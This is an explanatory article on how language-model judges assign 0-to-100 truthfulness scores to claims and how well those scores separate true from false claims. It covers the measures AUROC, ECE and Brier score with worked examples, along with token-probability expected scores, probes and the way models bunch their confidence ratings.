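# Truthfulness scores from language-model judges: how well 0-to-100 ratings separate true claims from false ones, and what step-by-step reasoning does to them

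## What a truthfulness score is and how it can be tested

A truthfulness score is a number, usually between 0 (false) and 100 (true), that a large language model gives when asked how true a claim is. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Judges are useful mostly because they can handle many claims. A judge can score a claim in seconds, while a professional fact-checker may need hours to check it. Researchers use judges to check hundreds of thousands of claims, to compare AI systems, and to provide a signal for training them.

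Whether the scores are suitable for that use depends on discrimination and calibration, and a judge can do well on one but badly on the other. Discrimination is how reliably true claims receive higher scores than false ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match the percentage of claims that are true. For example, if a judge is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it scores 80 are true.

### The prompt and the reply

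The wording that many later studies adapted comes from Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rate the truthfulness of short political statements, with 0 for "definitively false" and 100 for "definitively true", and reply with the number alone. Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*, kept the scale but had the model return JSON, a text format of named fields that a program can read without guesswork. Abridged, and with a claim filled in, such a prompt runs:

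> Rate the truthfulness of the following statement: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." Give a score from 0 (definitively false) to 100 (definitively true), but write a thorough analysis before you settle on it. Return a JSON object with the keys "explanation" and "score".

A reply in the required form might be:

```
{"explanation": "The wall is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from the Moon with the naked eye.", "score": 3}
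```

The researcher's program keeps the 3. To make sure there was always something to keep, Vergho and colleagues constrained the open models they tested with a formal grammar, so that only valid JSON could come out. The order of the fields varied. Their prompt for open models put the explanation first, while their GPT-4 version listed the score first and told the model, in a field description, to analyse before scoring. (A model that writes the number first has no written analysis to base it on.)

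Researchers began asking models for numerical ratings of their own answers shortly before these fact-checking prompts appeared. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) builds on two papers from 2022. In one, Stephanie Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to state in words how likely its answers were to be right, and the stated probabilities tracked its accuracy. In the other, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues gave a proposed answer back to the model, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word "true". Both methods rated answers to questions. In 2023 Pelrine and colleagues had a model write a numerical score for claims by politicians and other public figures, and by 2025 researchers were using the same kind of prompt with judges that could search the web.

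*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest applications of truthfulness scores. In the study, 19 models argued about politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a search-enabled version of GPT-4o scored each one. The mean score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. One of the main findings is based on such counts. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from information, 62% of its claims counted as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same procedure on 12,681 claims by a newer chatbot, and the mean score was 90.3.

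Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used a 0-to-100 accuracy scale to compare models in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Twelve models each wrote an opening reply to 400 participants from an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, and a search-enabled judge from the company Perplexity scored the statements. Mean accuracy ranged from 38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 62 for Qwen2.5 72B. People can check only a small fraction of the claims in studies of this size by hand, so the accuracy findings depend heavily on what the scores mean.

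### What a score of 70 can mean

A truthfulness score of 70 can mean three things, each implying a different chance that the claim is true. It can be a probability. "It rained in Bergen on 3 March 1954" is either true or false, and a judge with only the city's wet climate to go on might reasonably put the chance that it is true at 70%. The score can also be a grade of accuracy. A sentence that names ten medal winners and gets seven right is 70% accurate, but the chance that the whole sentence is true is zero. Finally, the score can be the judge's confidence in its verdict. If the verdict is "false", a score of 70 gives the claim a 30% chance of being true.

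Published prompts exist for all of these. *MArgE* (2025), a method that combines arguments from several models to verify claims, has the judge choose among five labels according to how likely the claim is to be correct, then converts the label into a probability ("true" becomes 0.95). *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses a JSON score from 0 to 5 for answers to questions, where 2 means a mix of true and false statements and 4 means "True but could be more precise". A judge with no doubt about a loosely worded answer should still give it 4 out of 5. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of how people use AI fact-checks, told its participants that a certainty score of 99% meant very high confidence in the predicted verdict and 1% meant very low confidence. The low end of that scale is odd when there are only two verdicts, because a system that is 1% sure of "false"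 ought to have answered "true".

The common 0-to-100 prompts leave unclear whether a score is the probability that a claim is true or a grade for how accurate it is. "Truthfulness" suggests a grade, while "definitively" suggests certainty. The prompts define only the two ends of the scale, where the difference hardly matters, since a plain falsehood that the judge recognises gets 0 either way. Scores in the middle are ambiguous, but researchers have had little reason to clarify them because they so often just count the claims on each side of 50. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, labelled the ends of their scale "completely inaccurate" and "completely accurate", which suggests a grade, and then reported the share of claims that scored above 50.

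The answer keys are mixed in the same way. Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4 on LIAR, a dataset of statements labelled by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that grades claims in six steps. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) defines a "half true" statement in its prompt as one that is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. Researchers usually reduce the six grades to true and false by splitting them in the middle, as Rivera, Godbout and colleagues did in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024). Half-true statements then count as true, so a sensible score of 50 for such a statement looks wrong, or at best undecided, against the key.

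A 50 can also stand for "no idea". Pelrine and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 to a prompt that allowed only 0 or 1, so they wrote a variant that offered 0.5 for statements with too little context. The PolitiFact-style prompt has a separate label for insufficient information. A bare numerical scale has no such option, so how a 50 is counted depends on the analyst's cut-off. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 284 of the 545 claims that counted as inaccurate had scored exactly 50.

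The most consequential mistake is to confuse a truthfulness score with verbalised confidence, also called stated confidence, which is the number a model writes for how sure it is of its own answer or verdict. The judge in the Great Wall example gives a truthfulness score of 3, so its confidence in the verdict "false" should be about 97. If a score s is a probability of truth and there are only two verdicts, the matching confidence is the larger of s and 100 − s, so scores of 3 and 97 express the same confidence.

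Rivera and colleagues used a similar rule, measuring how sure GPT-4 was by the distance of its truthfulness score from 50, averaged over repeated answers. They also used a second prompt that asked GPT-4 to rate its uncertainty about a score it had just given. Although they called this rating uncertainty, it worked as a measure of confidence, since verdicts rated above 50 were right 68.6% of the time and those rated below 50 only 52.1%. Results about truthfulness scores need care before they are applied to confidence ratings, and vice versa, because the same number means different things on the two scales. A judge that always answers 95 is accepting every claim if the number is a truthfulness score, but if it is a confidence rating, the judge may be calling some of those claims false.

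A prompt can state explicitly what the score means. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, had models return a single JSON field, as in `{"p_claim_true":0.9}`, and defined it as the probability that the exact displayed claim is true, not confidence in the response. They then tested whether the numbers behaved like probabilities by giving the model a claim and its opposite in separate calls. The two probabilities must add up to one. Grades of accuracy need not add up to 100, because the sentence with seven correct medal winners earns 70 while its denial is true and earns 100. Confidence scores should be equal, since a judge that is 97% sure a claim is false should be 97% sure that its denial is true.

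The definition did not ensure that the model's two answers added up to one. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.35 on average when fact-checkers had supported the claim. For refuted claims the average sum was 1.02, but only because sums above and below one offset each other, and the typical gap from one was 0.29. Imel and Qi had the model play a participant in a discussion and showed it a prior opinion and four peers' opinions, so the gap may be a different size for a judge that sees a claim by itself. The same test can be applied to such a judge without knowing which claims are true.

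### Three measures

With an answer key one can do more. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random true claim outscores a random false one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of true claims × number of false claims)

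The area under the curve is the share of pairs, each made of one true claim and one false claim, in which the judge gives the true claim the higher score, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of true claims that pass against the share of false claims that pass as the cut-off drops from 100 to 0. The area is 1 if every true claim scores above every false one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The result depends on the claims as well as on the judge. Lin and colleagues tested a Perplexity judge on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had rated, and obtained 0.97 on the 114 articles where the fact-checkers agreed and 0.79 on the 93 where they did not.

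For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the claims into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and frequency, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |mean score in group ÷ 100 − share of true claims in group|

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues group items into ten score ranges of equal width, while Rivera and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of items. Both apply the measure to confidence, so they use the share of correct answers instead of the share of true claims.

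The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score, as a fraction p, and the truth y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum over the N claims of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a judge that writes 50 every time gets 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes count for much more. A false claim scored 60 adds 0.36 to the sum of squared errors, while one scored 90 adds 0.81. The Brier score rises both when a judge ranks claims poorly and when its ratings are too high or too low overall, so an analyst can't tell from the Brier score alone which problem is responsible.

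### Ten claims worked through

Suppose a judge scores five true claims 95, 95, 90, 85 and 60, and five false ones 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10. Matching each true claim with each false one gives 25 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the true claim scores higher and as 0.5 if the two tie. The two true claims at 95 each score higher than all five false claims, which adds 10. The true claim at 90 scores higher than four and ties with one, which adds 4.5. The one at 85 scores higher than four, and the one at 60 scores higher than three. The total is 21.5, and dividing it by 25 gives an AUROC of 0.86.

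The squared errors add up to 0.1975 for the true claims and 1.51 for the false ones, so the Brier score is 1.7075 ÷ 10, or 0.171. The false claims rated 90 and 70 account for about three quarters of it. Treating ratings above 50 as "true" and those below as "false" classifies 8 of the 10 claims correctly.

Half of the ten claims are true, but their mean score is 65.5 and seven score above 50. Hackenburg and colleagues summarize their claims by the mean score and the share above 50. For this judge, both measures would overstate how much of the material is true.

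The ECE depends on how the claims are grouped. Sorting them by score and grouping them in pairs gives gaps of 15, 0, 27.5, 40 and 5 points, for an ECE of 0.175. Five bands of equal width (with scores on a boundary going to the lower band) give 0.235, and ten groups of one claim each give 0.305. More claims would shrink these differences, but two ECEs are comparable only if the grouping is the same.

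How well calibrated the judge appears also depends greatly on whether its scores are treated as chances of truth or as confidence in its verdicts. When each score is converted into confidence in the verdict, 10 becomes 90 and 40 becomes 60. Average confidence is then 81.5% and the verdicts are right 80% of the time, so calibration looks almost perfect. But the judge is underconfident when it calls claims false (76.7% average confidence, 100% correct) and overconfident when it calls them true (83.6% average confidence, 71.4% correct). These two errors nearly cancel in the overall average.

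Scores can be rescaled without changing their order. For example, squaring each score and dividing by 100 lowers the scores in the middle, while halving each score and adding 50 puts every score between 50 and 100.

| Score used | AUROC | Brier score | ECE, claims in pairs | Mean score | Right with a cut at 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s, as written | 0.86 | 0.171 | 0.175 | 65.5 | 8 of 10 |
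| s² ÷ 100 | 0.86 | 0.147 | 0.156 | 52.1 | 8 of 10 |
| 50 + s ÷ 2 | 0.86 | 0.283 | 0.338 | 82.8 | 5 of 10 |

The AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on which claim in each true-false pair scores higher, and squeezing the scores preserves their order. Measures that depend on the scores' actual values do change. The squeezed scores have a worse Brier score than a judge that always writes 50, and a threshold of 50 now classifies every claim as true. A judge that always writes 50 is perfectly calibrated on these ten claims but has an AUROC of 0.5.

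A correlation with human ratings also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. Hackenburg and colleagues validated their judge against two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages and found a correlation of 0.84. The correlation would be the same if the judge had added ten points to every score, so it supports comparisons between their experimental conditions better than it supports the mean score of 77.

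An analyst who knows the scale has shifted can move the cut to match. Moving it to 75 restores all eight correct verdicts for the squeezed scores. Real judges may need the same correction. When Pelrine and colleagues tuned the cut for GPT-4 on LIAR, the best value was 71.

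## How the judge produces the number, and what else can be read from it

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a number. At each position the model computes a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(logit of j)

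The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the judge checking the Great Wall claim has written its explanation and the characters `"score":`. It might give "3" a probability of 0.55, "0" a probability of 0.25 and "5" a probability of 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, so the score is 3. At temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same claim would get a 0 about one time in four. If a grammar constrains the reply, the software rules out every token that would break the JSON before choosing one. A parser then converts the text of the "score" field into a number.

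The analyst sees only the 3, so a 3 that had a probability of 0.55 looks the same as one that had 0.99. Much of the research on judges' scores is an attempt to recover that difference.

### The order of the fields

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so a score written before the explanation can't draw on that explanation. The explanation can depend on the score, however, and may amount to a defence of it. Recent reasoning models work through a problem before they begin the reply, so their scores can draw on that reasoning wherever the score appears in the reply. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) uses a score-first template, in which the judges' JSON begins with the verdict and a score from 1 to 5 and ends with the confidence and the rationale.

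Judges are sometimes more accurate when they give the verdict before the explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a stated criterion. They compared three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Verdict then critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings, measured by agreement with the majority of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

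That may explain why a critique sometimes hurts, but not why giving a verdict and then a critique also beat giving a verdict alone. The judge writes its verdict without a critique in both formats, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. The verdict-first judges were also more lenient than the critique-first ones. They recognised more of the criteria an answer met and fewer of those it failed. A fact-checking judge with the same tendency would accept more true claims and more false ones.

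### Replies without a usable score

The judge may refuse, answer in prose or reach its length limit before giving a number, which leaves nothing to parse. Small models often fail to follow the format. A pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) asked for confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen2-VL gave five usable replies out of five, while SmolVLM gave one out of five with the best of three prompts.

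The number of usable replies also depends on how strict the parser is. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked open models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Their parser looked for a number after the label "Probability:" and otherwise took the first standalone number between 0 and 1. This fallback supplied 331 of 19,604 scores, mostly because one model put its probabilities in bold and another sometimes left out the labels. When they switched to a 0-to-100 scale and required the label, they could keep only 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies. A fallback is riskier on that scale because it is more likely to mistake another number in the reply for the score. From "7 of the 10 medal winners are right, so I would say 65", the fallback would take the 7.

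Dropping the failures can distort the results, because they tend to have something in common. The largest loss in Kim and Kang's main experiment was about 10% of replies, in a case where one model's long answers ran out of space before reaching the probability. Refusals could distort the results more. If the judge in the earlier ten-claim example had refused to score the false claim it rated 90, dropping that claim would have raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without the judge being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

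A grammar that permits only numbers prevents missing scores, but it also forces a judge that would have refused to write a number. The analyst can't tell that number apart from a genuine rating. Allowing an empty value in the score field at least lets the analyst count the refusals.

### The expected score

If the software reports the probabilities at the position of the score, an analyst can average over everything the judge might have written. The result is the expected score:

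expected score = sum over all scores s of s × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the judge writes s. Two claims with the same most likely score can have very different expected scores:

| Score | Probability for claim A | Probability for claim B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected score | 88.5 | 60.5 |

At temperature 0, the judge writes 85 for both claims, but their expected scores are 28 points apart because the alternatives to 85 are slightly higher for claim A and much lower for claim B.

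In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that such pairs always exist. Suppose the judge writes score a with probability e and score m otherwise. As long as e is below one half, the most likely score is m, but the expected score is m + e × (a − m), which changes with e. With m = 85 and a = 15, the expected score is 78 when e is 0.1 and 57 when e is 0.4.

The expected score loses information too. A judge that is certain to write 50 has the same expected score as one that writes 0 half the time and 100 the other half. To tell these apart, an analyst also needs the spread of the possible scores.

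Expected scores have usually done better than single written scores, though the tests have mostly been on ratings of quality. Wang and colleagues counted how often a judge's ratings of two responses conflicted with its direct comparison of them. Using expected scores on a finer scale cut the conflict rate from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, found that expected scores better separated companies on a climate "A-List" from the rest.

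If some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as a space or the start of a sentence, the analyst should divide each score's probability by the total for all valid scores. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, gets the same result by applying the softmax only to the logits of the tokens 0 to 100. The softmax has to be applied to logits, but the formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies it to probabilities. Taken literally, this would flatten them almost completely. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge certain to write 95 would get an expected score of about 51.

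The same approach works for a judge that answers yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". It also examines a limit in one commercial service, which reports only the 20 most likely tokens at each position and so leaves out some of the 101 possible scores. The effect is usually small, but leaving out a 2% chance of a 0 can raise an expected score from 88.2 to 90.

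### Numbers made of several tokens

So far we have assumed that each number is a single token, which is true only of some models. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, the probability of "85" is the probability of "8" times the probability of "5" given that "8" came first. The first digit alone doesn't determine the score, because an "8" could become 8, 80 or 85, and a "1" could become 100.

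An exact expected score needs the probabilities for the second digit after every possible first digit. Commercial services report them only for the digit that the model actually wrote. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use a shortcut that treats the two digits as independent:

expected score ≈ sum over digits d of 10d × P(first digit is d) + sum over digits d of d × P(second digit is d)

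Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 95 and a 40% chance of writing 80. The exact expected score is 89. At temperature 0 the model writes "9", after which "5" is certain, so the shortcut gives 54 + 32 + 5 = 91, which is two points too high, an error that hardly matters.

The shortcut fails badly when scores have different numbers of digits. If the alternative to 95 is 100 instead of 80, the exact expected score is 97. The formula reads the "1" of 100 as a ten and gives 54 + 4 + 5 = 63, so a claim that the judge rates as almost certainly true appears seriously doubtful. Merdjanovska and colleagues worked with a model's confidence in its own labels, and on one dataset all the written values lay between 60 and 98, so they all had two digits. Truthfulness scores often need one-digit or three-digit values, such as 0, 3 or 100. With an open model, an analyst can instead try each first digit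 in turn and compute the exact value in about ten short extra runs.

### Sparse scores and finer ones

Merdjanovska and colleagues wanted finer-grained scores because the ones the model wrote were so repetitive. Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative and stated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were 95. Weighting the digits by their probabilities gave 630 different values.

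A user can use the finer values to set aside the labels the model is least sure of. With the written confidences, setting aside 23.6% of the reviews left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required also setting aside all the reviews tied at the next confidence value, for a total of 39.7%. With the weighted digits, setting aside 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured this benefit over all possible cut-offs with the AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. It is the average accuracy of the remaining labels as the share rejected rises from 0 to 100%, starting with the least confident. Across four classification datasets, weighting the digits raised the AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736. The AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. So the method mostly offers more places to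 put a cut-off and does little to make the confidences accurate.

It takes little computation, however. Averaging the written confidences from four separate replies took four times as much and gave an AUARC of 0.734, which is almost the same. AUARC can mislead when many items tie, because the curve then has few points, and straight lines between them pass through accuracies that no cut-off can achieve. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five methods, including one that used the share of four replies that agreed as its confidence. That method ranked first when they drew the curve with straight lines and last when they drew it in steps.

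### When token probabilities say little

Token probabilities are often unavailable. According to Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, no Claude model offered them as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models hid them whenever reasoning was switched on. Even available probabilities may be nearly constant. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare claims and summaries with source texts and return a yes-or-no verdict in JSON. The probability of the answer token exceeded 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. (Reasoning before the verdict can also push the probabilities towards certainty.)

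Qi and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well the probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones, which is different from how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC was 0.37 on news summaries, 0.52 on general claims and 0.51 on scientific claims. For three sizes of Qwen3.5, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the models tended to give wrong verdicts slightly higher probabilities. Token probabilities did much better on some of the checks that the researchers' company, Indeed, runs on AI-written text about job seekers. There, GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.91 for whether a text attributed any claims to the person and 0.72 for whether those claims were accurate.

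Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, estimates confidence from the judge's written analysis instead. The prompt tells the judge to extract each claim, look for evidence, label the claim, and then combine the labels into a verdict. A program computes the share of steps that agree with the verdict, the share of claims on the majority side, and the share of quotations that appear in the source. It also computes simpler features, such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words. A logistic regression, fitted on verdicts known to be right or wrong, combines these measures into one confidence value.

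One of the paper's examples shows how the signals can mislead. The judge checks three statements against a CV, verifies two and finds no support for the third, that the candidate led a team of 12. One unsupported statement is enough for a "no", so the verdict is clear. But by the paper's definition, only one of the three steps agrees with that verdict (the paper itself reports two), and a low share of agreeing steps is supposed to indicate doubt.

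The method still beat token probabilities on the public datasets, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 models. Part of that advantage comes from labelled examples, which the token-probability method did not use. On news summaries, Qwen3.5-27B's token probabilities do worse than chance. An analyst with the same labels would notice this and could reverse them, raising the AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637. Reversal doesn't close the gap in the other settings that Qi and colleagues report. A more basic limit is that an analysis can be consistent and wrong. In 59% of the errors on general claims, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the mistaken verdict.

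### Reading the model's internal state

A researcher who runs the judge locally can read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, as well as its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) altered and swapped these states to find out where a stated confidence comes from. The model formed a representation of confidence next to the answer, stored it at the first position after the answer, and later retrieved it from there to write the number. The stored representation also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not explain, so a stated confidence can contain information that those probabilities lack.

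Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of judges that reason and then choose the better of two responses. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. These probes used the hidden state from a middle layer at the last token to estimate the chance that the verdict was right. Radharapu and colleagues chose the weights to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts.

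The probes greatly improved calibration on new examples from the same collection. When Llama 70B judged which of two responses was correct, the ECE was 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe. Discrimination hardly changed. On JudgeBench, which the probes were not trained on, the same judge's AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was 0.580 with stated confidence and 0.581 with the probe. A probe therefore mainly corrects the level of confidence, and the correction may not carry over to other test sets. On RewardBench, an easier set, the probes' confidence estimates were too low, and stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six conventional judges.

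Radharapu and colleagues also compared four prompts that ask the judge to state its confidence. Two invited the judge to express uncertainty in its reasoning and two did not. Within each pair, one prompt used a scale of 0 to 1 and the other a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the Kuiper statistic, which is the range covered by a running total of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, added from the least to the most confident verdict. Lower values mean better calibration. J1 models have extra training as judges.

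| Judge | Uncertainty invited, 0–1 | Uncertainty invited, 0–100 | Not invited, 0–1 | Not invited, 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 0.148 | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.263 | 0.203 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.171 |

Inviting uncertainty helped three of the four judges, and the 0-to-100 scale did better in six of eight comparisons. The invitation may not be the only reason those three judges improved, because the printed prompt that included it also had the judge rate how likely the answer was to be correct, while the one without it had the judge rate its own confidence.

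### The same answer, measured differently

Whether written confidence or token probability works better depends on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, keeping each model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed. They varied the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. In one version that text was only the question, and in another it was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

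The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC for stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instructions. Telling the model to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to put token probability slightly ahead on average.

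The rule for marking answers also mattered. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.181 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. A claim that one method is better calibrated therefore means little without the full prompt and the marking rule. Kim and Kang recommend reporting both, and adding a ranking measure such as AUROC to the ECE. A cut-off chosen under one prompt may not work under another, so an analyst who plans to use a judge's token probabilities should read them under the prompt the judge will run on.

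Kim and Kang also ran a test closer to what a truthfulness judge does, in which they supplied an answer and the model wrote only the probability that it was correct. On average, the model rated the reference answer just 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong answer, and it gave both the same number in 46% of pairs. Wording had a larger effect. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the model rated the standard form 11.4 points higher than another equally correct form.

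## Which numbers judges use

In most tests, language models use about twenty of the 101 whole numbers on a 0-to-100 scale, mainly multiples of five, and most ratings fall on a few values near the top. This pattern describes how ratings are spread across claims, not how uncertain a judge is about any one claim.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models stating confidence in their own answers, not from judges scoring truthfulness. There is little reason for a model to rate its own answer near the low end of the scale, but a judge should use the low end for false claims.

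### Favourite values

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models 3,136 questions from three sets: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model answered at temperature 0 and then wrote its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

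| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Share of the top three values | Distinct values | Right when writing the commonest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
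| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of replies, compared with the 21% expected if the models had picked whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed absolute certainty in more than two thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those were wrong.

The paper's figures for discrimination are harder to trust. Gemini was right on 78% of the questions overall, so about 65% of its wrong answers must have had a score of 100. No right answer can score higher than that, and ties count half, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones could not exceed about 0.57 (or 0.64 on any one dataset). Dai and Wang report 0.79. Some of their accuracies also look too low. They report 78% for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, whereas OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4 in 2023.

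The bunching itself fits what other researchers have found, including in the film-review test described earlier.

### A ceiling that still ranks answers

Small models' ratings can be more extreme. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) registered hypotheses and analysis rules in advance, then gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, again at temperature 0. On average, 91.7% of usable replies had a confidence of 95 or more. Two models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 replies each.

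Yet the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, which is above chance for every model. To see how both can hold, suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong, and writes either 100 or 80. It writes 100 for 576 of the right answers (96%) and 340 of the wrong ones (85%), so nearly 92% of its replies are at the ceiling. With only two values, the AUROC has a simple form:

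AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers at the higher value − share of wrong answers at the higher value)

The AUROC here is ½ + ½ × (0.96 − 0.85), or 0.555. About 82% of the pairs tie and contribute half a point each. The rest of the score comes from the few replies at 80, most of which are wrong. The higher AUROCs in Cacioli's test must come from a larger gap between the two shares, or from differences between 95 and 100, which the count of replies at the ceiling doesn't capture.

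A ranking like this has little practical use. Setting aside every answer rated 80 would remove only 60 of the 400 errors and raise accuracy from 60% to 63%. Under Cacioli's screening rules, all seven models' confidence scores were invalid, meaning too uniform to show which answers to doubt.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, so the test is weak evidence on whether words work better than numbers. The prompt, which asked the models to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, may have led them to skip answering the question.

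The result does not extend to all models on trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 questions from the same collection, TriviaQA. After they corrected the answer key, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These estimates are rough because the two models gave only nine and eight wrong answers.

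### Newer models differ widely

Data from late 2026 show that not all models bunch their scores at the top. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, had twelve models analyse satellite data with software tools, answer questions about changes on the ground, and state their confidence from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 0.9 or more in 89.1% of its answered runs and was right in 84.9% of those. GPT-6 Sol wrote 0.9 or more in 41.3% of runs and was right in 96.4% of those.

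Anthropic's models rarely used the top of the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.9 or more in 1.9% of runs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 0.7%, and both were right in all of those runs. If anything, Opus was underconfident. It wrote less than 0.7 in 37.4% of runs, and 79% of those answers were right.

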